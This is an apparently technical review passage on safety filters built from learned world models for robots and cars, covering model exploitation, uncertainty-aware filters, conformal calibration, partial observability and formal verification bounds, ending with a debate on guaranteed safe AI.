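A safety filter built on a world model computes its safety values from the model's predictions, so errors in the model carry over to the safe set. Suppose the braking car's model has learned a braking rate of 5 m/s², but the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At 45 metres and 20 m/s, the model gives a safety value of 45 − 400/10 = +5 metres, while the true value is 45 − 400/8 = −5 metres. A switching filter using this model would let the car cruise until it was 40 metres from the wall and then brake fully, and the car would hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

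### Why optimisation makes errors worse

This error would do little harm if the car rarely entered the affected states, which at 20 m/s lie between 40 and 50 metres from the wall. But if faster trips earn more reward, the best policy in the model brakes at the last moment that the model predicts is safe, so training leads the car into those states. This is model exploitation, in which a policy optimised in an imperfect model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and earn high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

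Even unbiased model errors can make an unsafe state look safe, because the equation for the safety value takes a maximum over actions. Suppose every action in some state leads to a crash with a true value of −5 metres, and the model's error for each action is random, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A single action then looks safe about 5% of the time. With 20 actions, at least one looks safe 62% of the time, and with 100 actions, 99%. Errors in the cautious direction don't cancel this out, because the maximum keeps only the highest estimate.

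In practice, model errors may also tend to be optimistic. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *ICAT* that video-generating world models often understate or omit signs of danger and the severe outcomes of hazardous actions.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, studied whether optimising a policy in an imperfect model can be safe. They call a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they proved that such a pair exists whenever the model's ordering of policies differs at all from the real one, as long as policies can vary continuously and some policies are better than others both in the model and in reality. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. The result is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests, because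 a model's errors may leave the order unchanged, and a reversal may be too small to matter.

They therefore also worked out how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. Reversals in which both sides disagree by more than ε are impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most:

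H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For ε = 1, the maximum reward for one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 makes the horizon about nine times as long. The bound doesn't help with the car. When the dynamics are deterministic, braking at 4 instead of 5 m/s² always leads to a different next state, so δ is 1 however close the two states are. The theorem also applies to sums of rewards, whereas safety is defined by a minimum over time.

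Short horizons seem to limit exploitation in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that optimises actions over a short horizon and replans at every step. On one simulated task, the planner's predicted and actual returns differed little. But a safety check can't always use a short horizon, because the car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s even with good brakes.

The car's model could have the wrong braking rate for several reasons. The recordings may contain no hard braking, so the model has to extrapolate. The brakes may have worn since the recordings were made. Or braking may depend on something the camera doesn't show, such as brake temperature. Each problem leaves different evidence, so researchers have developed different remedies.

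### Situations missing from the training data

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a simple example of a wrong prediction in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car, with no recordings of the car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

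In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) call a model's output a hallucination when it looks plausible but no longer matches reality. The error can begin when the model encodes an image, predicts the next latent state, or turns that state back into an image, and later stages amplify earlier errors.

UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, checks whether the model was trained on enough data about the transition (the current latent state and the action), rather than only whether the predicted state resembles the training data, because the predicted state looks normal. Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, each starting from different random weights. The networks agree where the data determine the answer, but can disagree where there are no data.

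Each network predicts a bell curve rather than a single value, and UNISafe measures disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two networks predict the car's distance after the next step. If both predict 40 metres give or take 10, the average of their predictions is the same curve and u is 0. Both predictions are uncertain, but they match, as two correct predictions of a fair coin toss would. If one network predicts 40 metres give or take 1 and the other 50 give or take 1, the average has two separate peaks and u is about 0.69. So u increases with missing knowledge but not with ordinary randomness.

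Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. For a block-stacking task, Seo and colleagues held back 100 recordings. For each recording, they found the level of u that 95% of the steps stayed below, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these levels. With probability at least 95%, at least 95% of the steps in a new recording of the same kind will then count as familiar. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, since nobody has examples of the situations missing from the data.

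UNISafe then treats unfamiliar transitions as failures by changing the safety margin to:

min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

Here ℓ is the failure classifier of an ordinary latent filter and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the robot has failed or if the situation is too unfamiliar for the model to predict reliably. The filter learns its safety value from this margin in the usual way, so it can steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them, whereas a simple alarm would go off on arrival. If even the safety policy's action is unfamiliar, the robot halts and waits for a person, which suits a robot arm better than a car moving at 20 m/s.

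In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The researchers combined 1,000 recordings of careful driving with a varying number of random drives. The table gives the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Random drives in the data | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent filter | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
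| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe helps most when the data contain few failures, and the advantage disappears once the data cover the dangerous states. With 50 random drives, the ordinary filter accepted 30% of unsafe states and UNISafe accepted 5%.

The researchers also ran 1,000 trials in which a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one:

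| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last row shows why separating ignorance from randomness matters. Counting both prevented slightly more failures, but the arm ran out of time more than three times as often.

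A real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 recorded movements that had knocked over the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the ordinary filter had a stricter threshold.

A milder approach is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the task reward. When Seo and colleagues trained a block-pulling policy this way, it failed in 63% of trials. Adding UNISafe reduced failures to 26%, but 33% of trials then ran out of time. With a penalty, the policy can still enter unfamiliar states if the reward is high enough, much as an agent with a limit on average cost can accept some crashes in order to go faster.

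### When the networks agree and are wrong

UNISafe depends on disagreement being high wherever the model is wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* for the type of world model Dreamer uses. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks, then ran the same actions in the simulator to measure the true error. When predictions began from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its level for familiar states, while the true error kept growing.

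Berger and colleagues found evidence that the predicted states drift back towards regions that the training data cover well, whether or not the real system would go there. The networks agree there because each step looks normal on its own. These regions also seemed to coincide with successful behaviour, and the model systematically overestimated rewards. They suspect that better measures of uncertainty alone can't solve this and that the models themselves may have to change.

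UNISafe has some protection against this because its safety value is a minimum over time. One step with high disagreement makes the value negative, even if later steps look normal. But if the predictions drift away from reality without any such step, the filter does not detect the error.

### Dynamics that changed after training

Worn brakes are harder to detect from disagreement between the networks. The networks all learned from recordings made with good brakes, and the car's position, speed and action are all normal, so they all predict the old braking rate.

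Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement measure was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold when its safety values are inconsistent with one another, also failed, because a value function trained on the wrong dynamics can still be consistent with itself.

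Their filter uses the prediction errors that it observes while the robot is running. At each step, the world model has already predicted the current latent state, and the encoder now computes it from the new image. The filter takes these steps:

1. It measures the distance between the predicted and the observed latent state and adds it to a list of recent errors.
2. It sets a radius that should cover about 80% of the errors.
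3. It predicts the next latent state under the task policy's action and searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. If that lowest value is at or below the threshold, the safety policy takes over.

The filter adjusts the radius using adaptive conformal inference. If an error exceeds the radius, the filter moves from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 84th; otherwise, it moves to the 79th. Several large errors in a row therefore widen the search quickly, and accurate predictions narrow it slowly. A maximum radius, calibrated on held-out recordings, prevents the search from considering latent states that correspond to nothing real. The filter starts at this maximum because it has no past errors to use yet.

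In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 failing and 20 successful movements under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Failing movements rescued |
|---|---|
| As in training | Many with every filter |
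| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with the ordinary filter and ACoFi |
| Camera images delayed by 10 steps | Many with the new filter, half as many with the best alternative |

Delayed images don't change the dynamics, but they also make the model's predictions wrong, even though each image looks familiar. Searching for the worst state increased the time per step from 17 or 18 milliseconds to about 40, which was still fast enough for a controller running 15 times a second.

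The paper proves a loose limit on how often errors exceed the radius. With the settings of the real-arm experiment and a run of 100 steps, errors exceed it in at most 62% of steps, with probability at least 75%. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may be false once the filter starts changing the robot's movements.

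A reactive filter also works only if prediction errors appear early enough for it to respond. The slippery zone changed the car's speed immediately, but worn brakes cause no prediction errors while the car cruises. If the brakes were good when the car last used them, the filter may have narrowed its radius by the time the car is 50 metres from the wall, and the emergency stop will provide the first evidence of the fault.

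### Safety information that the robot can't observe

A model may also have plenty of current data but lack a quantity that safety depends on. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish two forms of this problem. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is failing now. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it has happened but don't give enough information to predict it.

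In an experiment on an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72 °C. An ordinary camera can't measure temperature, although melted wax looks different. The filter that used only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, the filter lifted it every time.

The problem was not visible in the usual accuracy figures. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's images labelled 87% of moments correctly, but mainly because most moments were safe. Kim and colleagues propose instead measuring the share of the uncertainty about the safety label that an image removes (mutual information). This share was 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for the infrared one.

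In a simulated example of this situation, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate, but the camera image doesn't show the overheating until the vehicle leaves the plate. The safety policy trained on these images stopped the vehicle on the plate, so it overheated while every image still looked safe.

Infrared data helped even when the robot had no infrared camera at run time. When a world model received only ordinary images but was trained to predict infrared ones too, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The ordinary images still provided no extra information about the current temperature, so the filter couldn't determine when to act and usually acted earlier than necessary. But unlike the filter trained without infrared data, it had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax.

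In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images showed spilled rice but not what was in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, which responds differently to full and empty bottles, this happened only once.

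The remedy here was to calibrate each filter's threshold on those 50 spills, aiming to miss at most 12% of them. The camera-only filter then had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 24%. In new trials with a full bottle, the arm spilled rice 14% of the time with either filter. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%. Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but the camera-only filter still lacked touch information, so it blocked most harmless pours.

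A world model can also lose information that the camera captured. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that information about obstacles faded from a driving model's latent state as the model predicted further ahead. When the planner was not given the obstacles' coordinates, it avoided none of them. Disagreement between networks indicated obstacles no better than chance.

### Caution and useful behaviour

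Every remedy makes the robot more cautious in some situations where it would have been safe. In UNISafe's simplest car test, loosening the filter's calibrated threshold by 0.3 raised the share of unsafe states accepted from 5% to 56%, while tightening it by 0.3 raised the share of safe states rejected from 7% to 15%. The same tradeoff arises when a policy trains on imagined data. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a strict threshold discards useful imagined experience, while a loose one admits states that the model can't predict.

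The papers measure the cost of caution in different ways:

| Study | Measure of safety | Measure of lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, blocks | Trials in which a block fell | Trials that ran out of time |
| Cao and Bansal, simulated arm | Episodes with a failure | Episodes that neither failed nor succeeded |
| Cao and Bansal, real arm | Failing movements rescued | Successful movements that no longer succeed |
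| Kim and colleagues, wax | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | How far below the limit the wax was when the filter acted |
| Kim and colleagues, rice | Spills from a full bottle | Harmless pours blocked with an empty bottle |

The share of unfinished trials also depends on the task policy. When Seo and colleagues used a policy that imitated demonstrations to pull out the block, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15%, but the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 4% to 28%. Cao and Bansal argue that unfinished episodes matter less than failures, because a failure is irreversible and a robot that has stopped can try again. That is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but less so for a car on a motorway, where stopping can be dangerous.

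In their simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the model's predictions, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often left the arm stuck because the arm kept entering states that the filter classified as unfamiliar, and each one triggered the safety policy again. Their own filter doesn't treat unfamiliar states as failures, so it could move the arm away from the vase and return control to the task policy. It had more failures than UNISafe but completed more tasks. Replaying recorded movements can't reveal this kind of stalling, because the recording continues whatever the filter does. UNISafe's 8% failure rate at Jenga comes from such replays, so it doesn't show how often the robot would have finished its move.

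## What can be verified about safety when the model itself was learned?

Every proof of safety is about some model, so a proof about a learned model applies to the real system only with a known bound on the model's error. For the car whose model had learned the wrong braking rate, a proof that it can stop in time would be correct for the model but not for the real car. An engineer who knew that the learned rate of 5 m/s² was off by at most 1 m/s² could redo the proof with 4 m/s², and the result would hold for the real car.

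Recorded data shows how wrong the model was in the situations it covers, but bounding the model's error in new situations also requires an assumption. If the engineer assumes a limit on how fast the dynamics change from one state to the next, they get a worst-case margin. If they assume that new situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, they get a guarantee that holds with some probability.

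### A margin for errors in the latent dynamics

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the worst-case margin for controllers that act on latent states in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. The model's error γ is the largest gap, over a region of physical states, between the actual and predicted rates of change of the latent state z.

Let h be a barrier function on the latent states with Lipschitz constant L. Suppose that the controller keeps dh/dt at or above −αh according to the model. An error of γ in the motion of z can change dh/dt by at most Lγ, so for the real system:

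dh/dt ≥ −α · h − L · γ

At h = −Lγ/α the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall further. The real system may leave the set where h ≥ 0, but it stays where h ≥ −Lγ/α. With L = 2, γ = 0.05 per second and α = 1 per second, h never drops below −0.1. If every latent state with h ≥ −0.1 is safe, the real system is safe too. The engineer therefore has to place the barrier inside the safe region by a margin proportional to the model's error.

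The barrier condition must also hold in the strip between h = 0 and h = −Lγ/α. At the outer edge of this strip, the controller has to be able to raise h at a rate of Lγ in the model. A car that is already braking as hard as it can cannot do this, so its barrier has to leave some braking power unused. The theorem also requires γ to be the largest error over a region, while the training loss that Lutkus and colleagues use averages the error over recorded data. A small average doesn't rule out a large error in a state that no recording contains.

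### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

An encoder discards information, so it may map a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state z. Lutkus and colleagues therefore count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. This is sound, but a single unsafe physical state is enough to rule out a latent state, and sometimes no latent states are left.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, turned this loss into a second margin. They call the physical states that share a latent state its fiber, and choose one reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect is how far the true safety margin can fall between the reference state and the worst state on the same fiber that the system can reach. If the latent barrier never exceeds the true margin of the reference state, the true margin always stays at or above

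−(Lγ/α + D)

where D is the largest fiber defect. Suppose a vehicle's temperature doesn't appear in the latent state and can lower the margin by up to 0.2. Together with the 0.1 from the model error, the true margin could then reach −0.3. To guarantee safety, the engineer has to shift the barrier by 0.3 and check the barrier condition again at the new boundary.

The fiber defect can also be infinite. In one of the paper's examples, the system has a visible coordinate x₁ and a hidden coordinate x₂ that grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Suppose the margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂ and x₁ stays at zero. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays there and the margin is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1 and its growth rate is one per second, it passes 1 after 2.3 seconds and the margin turns negative. The latent state is the same throughout both runs, so no monitor that receives only latent states and actions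 can distinguish them. The latent model predicts that state perfectly, so γ is zero and a filter that reacts to prediction errors, like Cao and Bansal's, would find none.

Mootz and colleagues show that this failure requires three conditions at once: the hidden quantity does not affect the latent state, it grows on its own, and the harm it does has no limit. If it affects the motion of x₁, a program can in principle infer it from that motion. If it decays, a finite margin covers it. If the harm is bounded, the engineer can plan for the worst case. In encoders they trained for a cart that balances a pole, the fiber defect indicated which ones had a useful safety bound, but the size of the model error did not.

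### Transition probabilities known only within ranges

For systems with random disturbances, verification usually uses a finite table. The verifier divides the state space into cells, and the table lists how likely each action is to lead from one cell to another. When the dynamics are unknown, an interval Markov decision process gives a range for each probability. The range has to contain the true probability for every state in the starting cell.

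*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) computes such ranges from recorded transitions and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Suppose a recorded step began in cell A and ended at x′. Had it begun elsewhere in A with the same random disturbance, it would have ended within a distance of x′ determined by the Lipschitz bound. The program draws a ball of that radius around x′. If the whole ball lies in cell B, every start in A would have led to B. If the ball only overlaps B, some starts might have.

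Suppose 700 of 1,000 recorded steps have balls that lie inside B, and another 150 have balls that partly overlap it. The probability of reaching B is then roughly between 70% and 85%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard correction for limited samples, widens this range to 67% to 87% at 95% confidence.

The planner then chooses the actions that make success most likely under the worst probabilities the ranges allow. The resulting success probability is a lower bound for the real system. If the risk of failure per step lies between 1% and 3%, the planner has to assume 3%, and it can guarantee only a 74% chance of ten safe steps in a row. If the risk were known to be exactly 1%, it could guarantee 90%.

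This works only if all the ranges are correct at once. *DARSY* (2026), a software tool for building these tables, ensures this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of ranges. It uses one batch of samples to choose which next cells to track and a separate batch to estimate their probabilities. It counts every transition to an untracked cell as a failure, which can only lower the guaranteed probability, so the guarantee remains valid.

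Nazeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to reach a parking space without hitting obstacles. The only state variables were the car's two position coordinates. They split each of 144 cells into nine smaller ones to keep the balls small, because the guarantees were useless otherwise. The table took 72 minutes to build from 200 million recorded steps and is correct with probability at least 95%. The data amount to about 1,300 steps for each small cell and control input. At the same density, a system with four state variables would need about 260 billion steps. The starting points were also spread evenly over the whole area, including the inside of the obstacles, so a simulator can provide such data but a real car can't.

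Lavaei and colleagues' grid bound also needs a Lipschitz constant, but theirs limits the transition density and is infinite for a system without noise. The constant here limits how far apart next states can be, so it is finite for the braking car. The ranges themselves account for uncertainty, so there is no separate error term that grows with every step, and the guarantee can cover tasks with no time limit.

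*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues, November 2026) reduces the number of ranges needed by estimating each state variable's next value separately. With four variables and 12 intervals for each, a full table needs 20,736 ranges for every cell and action, while estimating the variables separately needs 48. On test systems with up to four state variables, this raised the guaranteed success probability by up to 25 percentage points and cut memory use by a factor of up to 23. The method requires the random disturbances to affect each variable independently. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it at the same time would break this assumption, unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects.

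Another way to reduce the computation is to build the table in a latent space. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) did this for a system with 26 state variables controlled by a neural network. Their table lists which cells can follow which, without probabilities, and a starting cell passes only if every possible path from it reaches the goal safely. Several physical states can share a latent state, so a latent state can have several possible successors, and their regression method estimates the whole set. The proof needs a bound on how irregular the dynamics are, and an encoder whose structure lets them track where the unsafe regions end up in the latent space. The method can't verify an arbitrary pretrained encoder, and it assumes that the full state is observable, so it does not yet apply to a robot with only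 a camera.

### Calibrating a filter on held-out failures

Conformal calibration can set a safety filter's threshold without a Lipschitz constant or a bound on the model's error. Suppose a learned filter gives every proposed action a danger score and refuses those that score at or above the threshold. An engineer wants it to accept at most 5% of unsafe actions and has kept 99 unsafe actions out of training. The engineer multiplies 5% by 99 + 1, which gives 5, and sets the threshold at the fifth-smallest of the 99 scores.

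This works because the next unsafe action, if it comes from the same source as the 99 others, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ranked by score. The filter accepts the action only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it among the five lowest, so the probability of accepting it is at most 5%. This holds however good or bad the scores are, but with poor scores the threshold ends up so low that the filter also refuses many safe actions.

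The ranking argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. This assumption fails if the engineer calibrates the filter on dry roads and then uses it on ice. As with Cao and Bansal's filter, it may also fail once the filter changes what the robot does. In the maze study described earlier, Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left the extension to a planner's proposed actions for future work.

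Even when the assumption holds, the bound is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and a 5% level, about one set in twenty produces a filter that accepts more than 9% of unsafe actions. The bound is also an average over kinds of danger. At a 2% level, the filter on the maze planner's own latent state accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block.

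The number of examples also limits how small δ can be. A level of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe actions, so 1% requires at least 99 and 0.1% requires at least 999. Each must be an action that led to a failure or would have.

A per-decision guarantee becomes much weaker over a long run. If each decision has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the bound on the chance of at least one error in 100 decisions is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, that chance could be as high as 63%. To lower the bound to 1%, the engineer would need an error level of 0.01% per decision and at least 9,999 unsafe examples for calibration. The real risk may be far lower if the task policy seldom proposes unsafe actions, but calibration on unsafe actions doesn't measure how often it does.

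### Calibrated predictions and reachable sets

One can calibrate a bound on the model's prediction errors, rather than accept-or-refuse decisions, and then prove that no error within that bound leads to failure. Prediction errors occur at every step, so the calibration data don't have to contain failures.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, call their version Conformal Safety Analysis. For a fixed policy, it takes four steps:

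1. The learned model predicts the next K states from a given start.
2. The engineer runs the real system from 1,000 random starts and finds a radius for each time step, so that in 90% of runs every true state lies within its radius of the prediction.
3. For a new start, the program draws these radii around the predicted states. If none of the resulting regions touches the failure set, the start counts as verified.
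4. The program repeats this for N = 2,000 new starts and computes a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe for K steps.

The bound is:

( share of starts verified − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Here α = 10% is the share of runs that may leave the calibrated regions, and δ = 5% allows for the chance that the sampled starts are unrepresentative. If all 2,000 starts pass, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. Even a perfectly safe policy could not get a higher guarantee in these experiments. A stronger guarantee would need smaller values of α and δ, but a smaller α makes the regions larger and therefore harder to keep clear of the failure set.

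Exchangeability is easier to justify here than for a safety filter, because the calibration runs use the same policy and the same distribution of starts as the final system. But the theorem requires 90% coverage for each start, while ordinary conformal calibration provides it only on average over starts. With average coverage, the uncovered 10% could all fall among the verified starts. If half of the starts pass verification, the guarantee is then only 50% − 10% = 40%, not 50% × 90% = 45%, before the smaller corrections.

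Ma and colleagues also train the policy and the error estimates together, so that the regions stay small and away from the failure set. They tested the method in seven settings, including a cart with a pole, lane following, drones and two standard benchmark robots. For the cart, it gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other safe learning methods had any beyond 20. Each step lasts a twentieth of a second, so the guarantees covered at least 2.5 seconds, compared with at most one for the other methods. On two drone tasks, two of the other methods had guarantees over similarly long horizons, but only because their drones had learned to barely move. The method assumes the agent observes the full state, which the researchers name as the main open problem.

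In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a world model from camera images and measure its one-step errors in the latent space on held-out transitions. A second network predicts the typical shape of the error for each latent state and action, and conformal calibration sets its size. To cover a plan of T steps with a total error probability of δ, they calibrate each step at δ/T. For 5% over 20 steps, that is 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out transitions. These can be ordinary transitions, which are much easier to collect than crashes.

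The SLS² planner optimises a path together with the corrections the controller will make when the robot drifts off it. These corrections stop errors from accumulating, and the possible latent states form a tube around the planned path. The planner then moves the path until a failure classifier, also with a calibrated threshold, rates the whole tube as safe. The tube must also stay within the region of latent states that the calibration data cover.

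They tested SLS² in simulation with about 35 random starts and goals per task. For comparison, they ran the same planner without tubes and a latent safety filter of the kind that Nakamura and colleagues introduced:

| Task | Constraint | Safe with SLS² | Safe without tubes | Safe with latent filter | Safe and at the goal with SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | Keep the second joint within a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
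| Moving a cube | Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 94% |
| Two arms with a rope | Keep the rope away from an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 89% |

The planner without tubes satisfied the same constraint on its predicted path, so the gap in the second and third rows shows how much the model's errors matter. Even with no failures in 35 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 8%.

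*Pixels to Proofs* proves only that the latent states stay in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee doesn't cover mistakes by the failure classifier. The proof treats deviations from the planned path as linear. It also assumes that errors during planned motion are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, although an optimiser tends to find transitions that the model gets wrong. Nath and colleagues address this by collecting calibration data from varied random runs and keeping the tube in regions the data cover, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. They also tested the planner on two physical robot arms moving a rope, but without its safety constraints.

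### How many safe actions a guarantee costs

Any filter can meet a safety bound by refusing everything. How much a filter has to refuse depends largely on what information its encoder keeps. The fiber defect can't rank encoders when states are labeled only as safe or unsafe, because it reaches its maximum as soon as one safe and one unsafe state share a latent state. Mootz and colleagues therefore introduced the overlap, a measure that one can count from recorded transitions.

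Similar latent states and actions are grouped into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe transition. If 440 of 1,000 safe transitions lie in such cells, the overlap is 44%.

They prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe transitions. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in these cells, so a filter that refuses only these cells achieves the minimum.

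They then measured the overlap for the three designs from the maze study and calibrated a classifier for each at several levels. The planner's latent state is that of the world model trained without safety labels:

| Latent state | Overlap | Block hazards accepted at the 2% level | Safe actions refused at 5% | At 1% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 15% | 20% | 40% | 67% |
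| Trained with labels | 94–96% | 12% | 20% | 43% | 64% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 3% | 11% | 21% | 28% |

A stricter guarantee worsens the tradeoff with every encoder, but much faster when the encoder has discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter on the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

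The trained classifiers refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap would lead one to expect, since they can make different decisions within a cell and may accept a few unsafe actions. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of latent cells reduced it to about 85% for the planner's latent state and 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore better for comparing encoders at the same resolution than for predicting how a particular filter will perform.

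### Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of verification to advanced AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the braking car, the world model would be the equations of motion with a range of braking rates, the specification would be that d must not fall below zero, and the verifier would be a program that checks a barrier function. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

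The main objection concerns the world model. A car approaching a wall has two state variables, but an AI system that gives medical advice or designs molecules affects bodies and societies, which nobody can model as accurately. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it. If AI systems build the world model because people can't, people also need a reason to trust it.

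One reply is that the world model doesn't have to be accurate if it represents its uncertainty correctly. An interval model is a small example, since its guarantee holds for every set of probabilities within its ranges. But wide ranges lead to weak guarantees, as with the car whose probability of ten safe steps fell from 90% to 74%. The ranges also have to contain the true probabilities, and in the methods above that depends on knowing a Lipschitz constant. An engineer can probably supply one for a car, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent for the effects of a new molecule on the human body.

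Another reply is to check the world model while the system runs and switch to a simple fallback when observations contradict the model's predictions. This removes the need to prove in advance that the model is right everywhere. But the fallback must still be safe at the moment of the switch, and the contradiction must appear before the damage is done. The example with the hidden growing coordinate shows that such checks are not enough on their own, because the model's predictions remain perfect while the system becomes unsafe.

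Even a trustworthy world model would be of little use if no computer could check a policy against it. Dalrymple's 2022 Alignment Forum post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, lists the feasibility of this model checking as one of the hypotheses its plan depends on. Dalrymple suggests that capable AI could guide the search for a proof without anyone having to trust the AI. For example, an AI system could propose a barrier function for a drone, and a small, reliable program could check it. A bad proposal would waste computing time, but it couldn't make the program accept a false proof.

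The curse of dimensionality counts against this, because a world model that covers people and institutions would have an enormous number of variables. Better proposals help only if they let the checker treat large groups of states together, as a barrier function does, and a given system may not have a short proof of this kind.

Nazeri and colleagues' parking example suggests that collecting and processing data may become an obstacle before checking does. The example used 200 million samples, and turning them into a table of ranges that contain the true probabilities took 72 minutes. Computing the best policy and its guarantee from that table took less than a second. The example has only 144 cells, so it doesn't show how checking would scale, but better proof search would not have reduced the number of samples.

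## How is a learned safety function combined with learning the task?

A safety value function shows when a car has to brake, but a useful car also has to get somewhere. Engineers therefore have to combine the safety function with a policy that earns reward. There are three main designs, and they differ in what the task learner sees during training:

| Design | What the task learner sees | What keeps the trained agent safe |
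|---|---|---|
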